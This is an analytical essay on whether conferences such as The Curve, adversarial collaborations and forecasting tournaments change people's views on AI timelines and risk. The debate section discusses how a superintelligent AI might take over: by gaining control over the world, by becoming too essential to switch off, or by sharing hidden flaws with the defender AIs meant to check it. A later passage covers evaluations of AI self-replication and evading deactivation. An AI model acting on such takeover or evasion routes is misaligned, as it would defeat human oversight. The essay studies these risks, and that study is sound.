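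The best-known test of the idea is Pettigrew and Tropp's *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006), which combined 515 studies covering about 250,000 people in 38 countries. People with more contact tended to be less prejudiced. The average correlation was about −0.21, which means contact accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in prejudice. The relationship ran in this direction in 94% of the samples. Allport's conditions strengthened it, but it also appeared without them.

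Only 5% of the studies were true experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to have contact or not. Most of the others were surveys and field studies, where tolerant people may have sought out more contact. Pettigrew and Tropp checked for this by comparing samples by how much choice participants had about the contact. The average correlation was −0.28 with no choice and −0.22 with full choice, so self-selection doesn't seem to explain the result. Self-selection does limit who benefits at The Curve, since people who can't stand the other camp don't have to come. One person commented online that if they met employees of the leading AI companies, they would "probably just scream at them and get kicked out".

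Paluck, Green and Green (2019) set a stricter standard in *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated*. They accepted only studies that assigned contact at random and measured the outcome at least a day after contact began, and found 27. On average, contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.55. If prejudice scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had contact would be less prejudiced than about 65% of those who had none.

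This is a substantial effect, but Paluck and colleagues found reasons for caution. Larger studies tended to find smaller effects, as would happen if small studies with disappointing results often went unpublished. The effect also varied with the kind of prejudice and was largest for prejudice against people with disabilities. Nearly half of the studies used college students, and most of the few on adults over 25 found smaller effects than average. Pariser put the average age at The Curve in the mid-30s. In one large experiment, Christian and Muslim men in Nigeria took computer classes together for 16 weeks, far longer than a weekend. Their prejudice did not change, though they discriminated less than men in single-religion classes did.

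These findings make it plausible that a weekend in Berkeley leaves safety researchers and accelerationists liking each other somewhat more. They are much weaker evidence that it changes anyone's views on timelines, because the studies mainly measured how people rated the other group, how many friends they had in it, how they treated its members, and sometimes what they thought of policies such as affirmative action. One experiment asked students how widespread racial privilege was in the United States, which is closer to a factual question but still very different from asking when a technology will arrive. The research is more relevant to Leicht's grand bargain, which depends on each side trusting the other to keep its word.

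The groups also differ in that AI camps consist of people who share certain beliefs. A Christian who comes to like Muslims can remain a Christian, but a skeptic who becomes convinced that AGI is three years away is no longer a skeptic and may lose standing among other skeptics. Liking the other camp is much easier than joining it, and there is no reason to assume that liking usually leads to joining.

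Contact could still change forecasts indirectly, because people give more weight to the opinions of those they trust. Suppose a skeptic who expects AGI in 2050 spends an evening with a researcher who expects it in 2030. If the skeptic gives the researcher's estimate 10% of the weight and their own 90%, their forecast moves to 2048. If the two become friends and the researcher's share rises to 40%, it moves to 2042, although the skeptic has learned nothing more about AI. The added trust improves the forecast only if the researcher is good at predicting AI progress, and friendship is poor evidence of that skill.

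## What live debates and joint sessions establish

A person can change their forecast because they trust an opponent, without learning anything about AI. To learn something, they have to hear the opponent's reasons and work out which ones they dispute. Attendees of The Curve in 2025 described three attempts at this: a session in which two rival forecasters listed what they agreed on, a debate about whether a highly intelligent AI could take over the world, and a dinner argument about how much AI can speed up its own development.

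### Where Kapoor and Kokotajlo agreed

The teams of Sayash Kapoor and Daniel Kokotajlo had argued in public before. In June 2025, Kokotajlo debated Kapoor's co-author, Arvind Narayanan, on Bankless' podcast *LIMITLESS*. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, also wrote a rebuttal, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, to the normal technology view. It disputes six claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict "speed limits" apply to AI progress.

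At The Curve, Kapoor and Kokotajlo discussed where they agreed. Pariser noted that both accepted forecasts that the size of the coding tasks AI can carry out independently might quadruple within a year and that revenue in 2026 might reach $60 billion to $70 billion. They also agreed that there is a large gap between rapid laboratory progress and real-world use. Even Kokotajlo's team was not confident that AI would contribute 1% of GDP by 2028.

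The journalist Timothy B. Lee explained this gap in an article for Understanding AI. Electric motors went on sale in the 1880s, but factories didn't use them widely until the 1920s, because owners had to redesign buildings laid out around a single steam-driven shaft. Lee expects companies to need years of similar trial and error with AI. Gary Marcus, who was on a panel with Lee at the conference, had written in a newspaper article that 95% of companies that tried AI saw little or no return. Lee checked the original study and found that this failure rate applied to custom-built business tools, while 40% of trials of general-purpose models such as ChatGPT led to successful use.

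Kapoor and Kokotajlo still disagreed about recursive self-improvement. Kapoor thinks AI will need experience in the real world to keep getting better, so slow adoption also slows the technology. Kokotajlo thinks that AI systems able to do AI research could make most of the progress inside a company, before the rest of the economy has adapted.

### The joint essay

On November 12, 2025, about five weeks after the conference, the two teams published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out eleven points of agreement. The project began before The Curve. Three of the participants, including Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, had attended a workshop that July at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Carlini later brought the whole group together and wrote the first draft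 from conversations at The Curve, at the Georgetown center and elsewhere. These conversations may have included the public session, but the essay doesn't mention it.

Participants at the workshop spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none. Waiting a year or two may therefore not show who is right. For example, if both sides give a 70% chance that AI will beat experts on a certain test by 2027, and it does, that result won't be evidence for one side over the other.

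Some of the eleven points are true almost by definition. Both teams agree that AI will be a normal technology before "strong AGI" exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade. They define strong AGI as AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything humans do, faster and more cheaply, which few people would call normal. The essay does not settle the harder question of whether anyone can build it soon. Kokotajlo and his co-authors Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033, two to four years later than their dates in April. They attributed the change to events and to improvements in their forecasting model.

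Other points of agreement are more substantial. Both sides think it is possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI will match or beat human experts on all the tests in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Yet none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. "Possible" is vague, since one person might mean 15% and another 60%. Still, these answers show that the short-timeline believers don't predict success at everything and that the skeptics don't predict stagnation.

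The agreements on policy are the most useful, because a legislator could act on them without deciding whether to believe Kapoor's or Kokotajlo's timeline. Both teams want AI companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test systems during and after training, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They agree that nobody yet knows how to ensure AI systems share human values, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. They also think a company should not be able to make rapid, self-reinforcing progress in secret.

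The two sides share this common ground while still holding different forecasts. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, included a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and Kokotajlo's. They conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong and that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI [recursive self-improvement] is achieved", which confirms that RSI is a crux for them. But a reader of the joint essay pointed out that AI might do 60% to 70% of the work of AI research while humans still supply the creative ideas. Both teams could plausibly say they had expected that outcome. Kapoor and colleagues were still working on measurements that would distinguish the two futures.

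### How the shared forecasts turned out

The forecast about coding tasks was too cautious, at least by METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. METR estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months before the conference, could complete tasks of roughly 25 minutes with 80% success. In May 2026, the Mythos preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, about seven times as long. The ratio is rough because METR changed its set of test tasks in between, but a quadrupling would have required only 100 minutes.

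This comparison depends heavily on the success rate. At 50% success, METR's estimate for GPT-5 was more than two hours. Someone who compared that with Mythos's result at 80% would conclude that AI had barely improved. Pariser did not record which rate Kapoor and Kokotajlo had in mind, but growth was rapid if both figures use the same rate.

The revenue forecast is harder to check, because Pariser didn't record which companies it covered or whether it meant money received during 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Annualized revenue projects a recent period's sales over a full year, so a fast-growing company receives less than that during the calendar year. Suppose the combined figure was $30 billion at the start of January and grew at a constant rate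 to $100 billion by the end of July. Even with no growth after that, the two companies would take in about $76 billion in 2026. The forecast was therefore probably too low, unless it covered only one company.

The revenue result counts somewhat against Kapoor's view that adoption would be slow, since customers are paying for AI they have started to use. But $100 billion is only about a third of 1% of the American economy, even if all of it came from American customers, and it doesn't show that businesses have reorganized around AI.

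One of the joint essay's predictions already looks doubtful. Both teams expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In December 2026 Anthropic posted a paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question in mathematics. An internal model found the argument, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* This is much closer to independent discovery than either team expected so soon, even though mathematics isn't an experimental science and humans had posed the question. Two opponents can agree and both be wrong, so their agreement shouldn't be treated as confirmation from two unrelated sources.

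### Whether greater intelligence brings power

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organization Redwood Research, debated Lee on whether AI agents will be hard to keep under control. Lee disputed the premise that intelligence alone would allow a superintelligence to take over the world. He argued that the world is chaotic and that other AIs, perhaps slightly less intelligent, would be watching for trouble. Pariser found this compelling but recorded much less of Shlegeris's side.

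Lee had set out his case at greater length in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He accepted that AI might surpass humans soon enough to deserve attention now, but doubted that it would then become powerful enough to kill everyone. He argued that living organisms, wars and elections are too complex for anyone to predict well by thinking alone, so even a brilliant planner has to run experiments, which take time and often fail.

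Lee also thought that chess, which people who fear superintelligence often use as an example, is misleading. Both players see the whole board and start with equal forces, so a small advantage in skill can decide the game. An AI trying to seize power would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. Lee pointed to the scientists who helped the Allies win the Second World War. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing may have been more intelligent than the politicians they served, but neither ended up with much political power. Their ideas needed factories, soldiers and money that other people controlled.

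The replies to Lee are strongest on unpredictability. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It website, gives the example of the chess program Stockfish. A human can't predict its next move but can easily predict that it will win. In an online discussion titled *superintelligence is not omniscience*, a commenter observed that an expert pinball player doesn't calculate the ball's whole path but keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it. A reader of Understanding AI gave the example of fusion reactors, which hold extremely chaotic plasma in place by making very fast corrections, so speed and force can make up for poor prediction.

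These examples show that someone can control a system without being able to forecast it. But the reactor's computer already operates powerful magnets, and the pinball player already has the flippers. An AI would first have to get comparable means of acting on the world, which brings the argument back to Lee's point about resources. Another reader suggested that people might give AI those means by making it so essential to the economy that switching it off would do enormous damage. The AI then wouldn't need to defeat the institutions that hold power, because they would have voluntarily handed over much of that power.

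Lee's argument about rival AIs depends on how far ahead the leader is. He expected the first superhuman AI to be only slightly more intelligent than the smartest people and competitors to catch up within a few months, so people could ask the second-best AI for help against the best one. At the normal pace of progress, a three-month lead may not matter much. But if the leading company's AI makes research ten times faster, three months is enough for two and a half years of ordinary progress, and the second-best AI may not be much help. Lee said that a takeover might be plausible if an AI could, as Yudkowsky and Soares guess, "crack the secrets of DNA" in a week.

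People would also need the second-best AI to be on their side. Lee thought they could make helpful defenders by copying and retraining leading models. But if competing companies train their models in similar ways, the models might share a hidden flaw. The debate did not settle how large the lead would be or how reliable the defenders would be, and learning more about either could change someone's mind about the danger.

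Pariser's opinion of who had the better argument is weak evidence of which side is right, because he was already more sympathetic to people who think the world is impossible to predict. The blogger who had avoided the timeline debates missed this one too, but had expected it to be one-sided, presumably in Shlegeris's favor. An audience vote before and after the debate would have shown whether anyone changed their mind, but a more persuasive speaker might still have won with a worse argument.

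### The dinner argument about AI research

Nathan Lambert and Ryan Greenblatt agreed on much about automation and gave only slightly different dates for it. They disagreed about how fast progress would be afterward. Lambert expected computing costs and growing complexity to hold it back. He wrote in Interconnects that AI companies used to need little more than a trained model, but now they also have to build tools, products and elaborate systems for running the model.

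Lambert's forecasts describe a gradual handover of work. The dates in the table count from October 2025.

| What AI will do | Lambert's range | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Automate much of the engineering in academic AI research | Within 2 years | By late 2027 |
| Do 80–90% of a research engineer's work | 1–3 years | Late 2026 to late 2028 |
| Help engineers test any idea that a leading company's scientists propose, with some human oversight | 3–4 years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
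| Fully replace the research engineer | 3–7 years | Late 2028 to late 2032 |
| Fully replace the AI researcher | Not in the next 5–10 years | Not before 2030–2035 |

Lambert considers the gap between 90% and full replacement important because a runaway acceleration requires removing humans from the process. He added that to replace a worker, AI has to outperform a worker who is also using AI. He expected AI to be good at combining ideas from existing fields but "awful" at producing the brilliant insight that comes from being immersed in a subject.

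An invented example shows what Lambert and Greenblatt were arguing about. Suppose an AI company needs 40 days of engineering and 60 days of running experiments on expensive computers to make an improvement. If AI removes 90% of the engineering time, the project takes 64 days instead of 100, which makes the company about 1.6 times as fast. Removing the other 10% would only bring it down to 60 days, because the experiments are now the bottleneck.

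If growing complexity makes the next improvement require 50% more of everything, the project takes 96 days and nearly all of the gain is lost. This is roughly Lambert's prediction. But AI might absorb much of that complexity, as the reader of Interconnects suggested. If the engineering alone grows by 50%, the project takes 66 days and the company keeps most of its advantage. AI might also choose better experiments and so need fewer, which would help far more than saving the last few days of engineering.

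### What 2026 added

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that AI can substantially speed up AI research. Using Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, the month of the dinner. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

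This counts against Lambert's expectation of a very consistent pace. It's also more than automated engineering alone could achieve in the example above, where removing all 40 days would make the company less than 1.7 times as fast. Perhaps experiments take up less of the real work than the example assumes, or AI is helping to choose them, or part of the gain came from other sources such as extra computing power.

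Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment. These findings are close to Lambert's prediction that engineers would get much more help while overall progress continued at about the same rate.

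Both findings could be correct. Anthropic may use AI more effectively, or the two measures may respond differently to the same improvement. The situation may also be changing quickly. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. This is hard to reconcile with the October report unless the effect is very recent or he meant something much weaker than AI doing research on its own.

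People use the term in very different ways. In his article after the conference, Lee counted more than 30 ways Meta had used its Llama models to filter or create training data for a later version. By a loose definition, that was already AI improving AI, though humans oversaw the process. Lee expected it to be "many years—if ever" before companies stopped hiring people to oversee it.

Tests of whether AI can produce the ideas mostly support Lambert. Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the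 questions rejected both results. These tests are small, and the mathematical discoveries of 2026 are a reason not to assume that AI will remain unable to produce good ideas for long.

Settling the dinner argument would require separating the gains from faster engineering, better experiments and more computing power. METR may have seen evidence that helps with this, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. Lambert and Greenblatt therefore can't use that evidence to resume their argument in public.

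### Arguing about dates in a shared scenario

Lambert saw a risk in the habit of debating only the dates of the *AI 2027* sequence, in which AI replaces research engineers, then AI researchers, and then possibly sets off runaway progress. If someone gives each of these three steps a 70% chance, given the one before, the chance that all three happen is only about 34%. Two people can argue over whether the last step comes in 2028 or 2033 without mentioning the 66% chance that it never comes.

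The sequence could also fail in ways that a debate about dates would miss. In a 2025 talk, Helen Toner discussed the possibility that AI will stay "jagged", excellent at some tasks and poor at others that seem equally difficult. Some work is hard to check, some involves opponents who adapt, and some depends on context that is difficult to give a chatbot. Choosing a venue for an event, for example, may require visiting it. An AI that proves theorems but can't reliably book a flight is hard to place on a single line from today's systems to superintelligence, and asking when it will reach AGI may not be very informative.

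A shared scenario also influences which topics get attention. Lambert had expected more discussion of China's freely downloadable AI models, but these seemed to matter less to people whose main question was how quickly AI would progress. He was also struck that nobody was talking about how the models work or how companies train them. Those details help determine how likely the scenario's next step is.

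Still, the scenario gives people something specific to disagree with. Lambert could accept its first step, reject its second for the next five to ten years, and explain why. Without agreed steps, people can talk past each other. One reader of Interconnects, a self-described outsider, complained that people seem to mean the birth of a new god when they say they will automate AI engineering.

A panel can challenge the whole scenario by including people who don't organize their thinking around it, as Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center did with its public panel *AI Triad* on November 5, 2025. Jason Crawford of the Roots of Progress Institute represented the accelerationists, Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund represented the safety side, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute represented the skeptics. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain moderated. The center described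 skeptics as people who object to stories of both salvation and doom and focus on how AI worsens existing inequalities. That makes them closer to critics of present harms than to people like Kapoor, who have a rival forecast.

The panel could therefore ask whether AGI's arrival date should be the main subject at all, a question that a debate over timelines leaves out. But it lasted only an hour, which three speakers shared with a moderator and an audience. Each panelist had perhaps fifteen minutes, enough to object to the scenario but hardly enough to work through one of its steps, as Lambert and Greenblatt did over dinner.

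## What months of structured disagreement achieve

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a five-month tournament in 2022 and a two-month project in 2023, both designed to get people who disagreed about AI to engage with each other's arguments. Most of the disagreement remained. The studies are old by the standards of AI, since the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they dealt mainly with whether AI will destroy humanity rather than when AGI will arrive. But they show what can happen when the two sides get far more time and structure than a weekend conference allows.

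### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the dangers of AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The organizers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that might stop short of extinction, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported that neither group had persuaded the other much, although the two often agreed about what AI would do in the short term.

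Some readers thought this was a poor test. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments for AI risk and couldn't absorb them while working on a dozen other questions. One participant, Peter McCluskey, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of these were about how well AI would do on tests: competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU), reading comprehension (QuALITY) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

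| Actual result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The experts' better AI forecasts are therefore little reason to think they are also closer to the truth about extinction. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, so assuming that the world changes slowly worked well in general, though not for AI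 tests.

### Eight weeks with twenty-two people

The 2023 project was an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree use agreed methods to find what divides them and what would settle the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven skeptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters. For the concerned side, they looked for people likely to put the chance above 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. They recruited eleven safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

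The project ran from April 1 to May 31. The skeptics read a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history, and most of them questioned AI risk experts in three one-hour sessions. Both sides argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent, in which the two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

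The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people, or below $1 trillion in annual output, for at least a million years. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but discussion doesn't explain all of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began. Only one of the six cited the kind of fact that a discussion might supply, about how often other species died out after humans arrived. The skeptics' forecasts barely changed as a group, with the median rising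 slightly and the mean falling from 0.54% to 0.46%. The study had no comparison group that only followed the news for two months, so it can't separate the effects of the arguments from those of events.

### How to score a crux

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. The researchers compared these questions by calculating how much each answer would reduce the disagreement between two people.

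Suppose a safety researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and a skeptic puts it at 2%. Their crux is whether testers will catch an AI secretly copying itself to other computers by 2030.

| | Safety researcher | Skeptic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe, forecast today | 20% | 2% | 18 |
| Chance that testers catch an AI | 50% | 10% | |
| Risk of catastrophe if they do | 30% | 11% | 19 |
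| Risk of catastrophe if they don't | 10% | 1% | 9 |

Each person's conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each condition is, must average to their starting forecast to be consistent. For the safety researcher, half of 30% plus half of 10% is 20%. For the skeptic, a tenth of 11% plus nine-tenths of 1% is 2%.

The two people disagree about the probability that testers will catch an AI, but the next step requires a single figure. Rosenberg and colleagues combine such estimates by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Here, odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 9 combine to 1 to 3, or a 25% chance. The expected gap is 0.25 × 19 + 0.75 × 9, or 11.5 points. Learning the answer would therefore remove an average of 6.5 of the original 18 points, about 36% of the disagreement.

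This works only because the two people expect different outcomes. Suppose the skeptic also gave a 50% chance that testers would catch an AI, and put the risk at 3% if they did and 1% if they didn't. The gaps would be 27 and 9 points, which average to 18, so the expected disagreement wouldn't shrink. Two people who give the same odds on a question can't expect its answer to bring them closer, even if they would react to it very differently. This helps explain why it was such a problem that the Georgetown workshop found no strong disagreements about the near future.

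The study's rankings use a logarithmic score, which gives more weight to changes in very small probabilities. Otherwise, a skeptic's doubling their forecast from 0.1% to 0.2% would hardly affect the rankings.

By this measure, one of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. The researchers illustrated its value with a typical pair, a skeptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. The skeptic would barely react to either answer. The concerned participant would go up to 30.5% if the evaluators found these abilities and down to 19.4% if they didn't. On average the gap would shrink from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%. (Weighting the two gaps as in the invented example gives 21.7. The published figure seems to apply the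 percentage from the logarithmic score.)

The two people would disagree more if evaluators found the dangerous abilities. Their disagreement is expected to narrow only because years might pass without such a finding, and the concerned participant would then become less worried.

### What would change their minds

The table shows median answers for some of the other questions. The starting forecasts were 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the skeptics. Each figure is a group median, so the numbers in a row don't have to be consistent with each other as one person's answers would.

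| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens (concerned / skeptics) | Risk of catastrophe if it does (concerned / skeptics) |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% |
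| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematics problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% |

For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would be far less worried if alignment researchers became less worried, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question wouldn't change their view at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably assumed that people whose reasoning they trust would change their minds only for a good reason, and weren't planning simply to copy them. A skeptic at a conference may therefore learn more from one fellow skeptic who has become worried than from many safety researchers who always were.

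Several popular topics turned out to matter very little to the disagreement about catastrophe. The median person in each group wouldn't change their risk forecast if American economic growth averaged 4% or more until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before release. The groups also gave similar odds, 65% and 70%, that AI would reliably write long, bug-free programs by 2030.

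Even a historic result in mathematics by AI would do little to settle the two groups' disagreement about whether AI is dangerous. The list of problems includes the Collatz conjecture and the Millennium Prize problems still open in 2023, and both groups thought AI was unlikely to solve any of them by 2030. By their own answers, a solution would leave the skeptics' risk estimate near 0.1% and make the concerned group slightly less worried.

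However, people may not know what would change their minds. Concerned participants generally didn't expect new AI policies to affect their forecasts much, but several later lowered their forecasts because of the political response to GPT-4. Their answers also depended on how long they thought. For example, they estimated the risk of existential catastrophe if AI caused two disasters, the second much larger than the first. In a ten-minute exercise, the concerned group's median estimate was 37%, well above their starting forecast. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, it was 17%, well below their starting forecast.

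### Why the groups stayed apart

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the two groups still disagreed. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group's summary of its opponents' case closely resembled what the opponents had written. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence in one place and strong evidence in another. "Moderate" seems right, because some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and people can summarize an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

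Expectations about the more distant future explain more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Skeptics expected a long tail of tasks that would still need people, slow progress in robotics, and perhaps a decision not to deploy powerful AI widely.

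The groups were much closer on a wider set of disasters over a longer period, which included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in human well-being. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of them in the next thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30%. The concerned group put most of that risk before 2100 and the skeptics put most of it after 2200, so part of their dispute about risk is about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) took these forecasts as a sign that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe.

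These forecasts reflected different ways of reasoning. Skeptics wanted real-world demonstrations and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. They tended to think that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants tended to think that many things must go right for it to survive. People who agree about every step can still get opposite answers, depending on which outcome they treat as the default. If catastrophe requires five independent events, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 3%, but if survival requires five such events, the probability of catastrophe is about 97%.

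Other adversarial collaborations have shifted beliefs more. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some of the last group said their joint studies had shown when each side's theory holds. The participants in the 2023 project had no experiment to run, and their main question won't have an answer until 2100.

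### Causes, forecasts and values

Better evidence about AI would do little to reconcile the two sides if they mainly wanted different things. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looks for the source of the disagreement in what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. The study used several language models to break each guest's argument into definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and values. The models then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and identified root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

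The models found 7,526 pairs of arguments about existential risk that had contradictory conclusions. Claims about cause and effect made up 40% of the root disagreements, forecasts 26%, current facts 19% and values 11%. For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee control of superintelligence, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

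The pattern was similar for jobs, where forecasts accounted for 48% of root disagreements and values for only 7%, but values accounted for about a third of the disagreements about AI companions. An AI companion may make someone less lonely, but people can still disagree about whether this counts as human connection.

These results suggest that disagreements about AI risk are more about causes and forecasts than about values, at least among podcast guests. Speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked. This is better evidence that the models extracted arguments well than that they later sorted the disagreements well.

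The method also compares people who are already discussing the same risk, so it can easily miss a dispute about which risk deserves attention. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue that researchers focused on present harms and those focused on losing control of AI differ in values as well as forecasts. The first group gives priority to people who are already disadvantaged, while the second tries to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. Organizers who invite both groups should expect more conflict over values than the podcasts suggest.

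A disagreement about causes may also be hard to resolve. The two groups in the 2023 project disagreed about what counts as good evidence, which none of the five categories covers. Koçak and colleagues cite that project in support of their conclusion, and its results do point away from moral conflict as the source of the disagreement. But the project also found that answering even one of the best near-term questions would remove only about a twentieth of a typical pair's disagreement.

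### What carries over to a weekend

Participants spent most of the eight weeks reading, writing and forecasting, so the project gave them less contact with opponents than its length suggests. The researchers moderated about 35 one-hour calls, each between two opponents, which averages about three hours for each of the 22 participants. There were also a few calls without a moderator. Sayash Kapoor spent about three hours in a single session at The Curve in 2025. A conference also lets people meet in person, and Rosenberg and colleagues wondered whether that would have made their project more successful.

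Conference guests can easily copy the exercise of summarizing an opponent's view before answering it. The 2023 project suggests that people can do this well, but gives no reason to expect them to agree afterward. Scoring cruxes is harder to fit into a weekend because each guest would have to write down several probabilities. The concerned group's reversal on the disasters question shows how unreliable quick answers can be.

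The small change in extinction forecasts is weaker evidence about timelines. The researchers chose people with extreme disagreements, and someone who starts at 0.1% can consistently give at most a 10% chance of ever raising their forecast to 1%. Someone who gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2035 could easily expect to be at 20% or 60% a year later. The 2045 and 2450 dates come from a single survey, so they can't show whether discussion moved anyone's timeline.

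Forecasts about timing can also be tested much sooner than a forecast of extinction by 2100. Two guests who disagree about whether there will be AGI in 2035 could write down what they expect AI to do by the following October, choosing tasks on which their forecasts differ, and check those forecasts when they next meet.

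## What participants say changed, and how it could be measured

Few guests at The Curve seem to have recorded a forecast before they arrived, so the evidence about changed minds is mostly what they published afterward. For the 2025 edition, this includes eight short reflections that the organizers collected and six articles, including *Bending the Curve* (2025) by Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who walked away from an argument about timelines. None of the fourteen writers reported a change in when they expect AGI. The table roughly sorts them by the main change they did report, though several accounts could go in two rows.

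| Main change reported | Writers |
|---|---|
| Knowledge or ideas about AI | Allen, Isler, Pariser, Toner |
| Opinion of other groups | Hammond, Ross, Worley |
| Possible alliances | Clark, Givens, Leicht |
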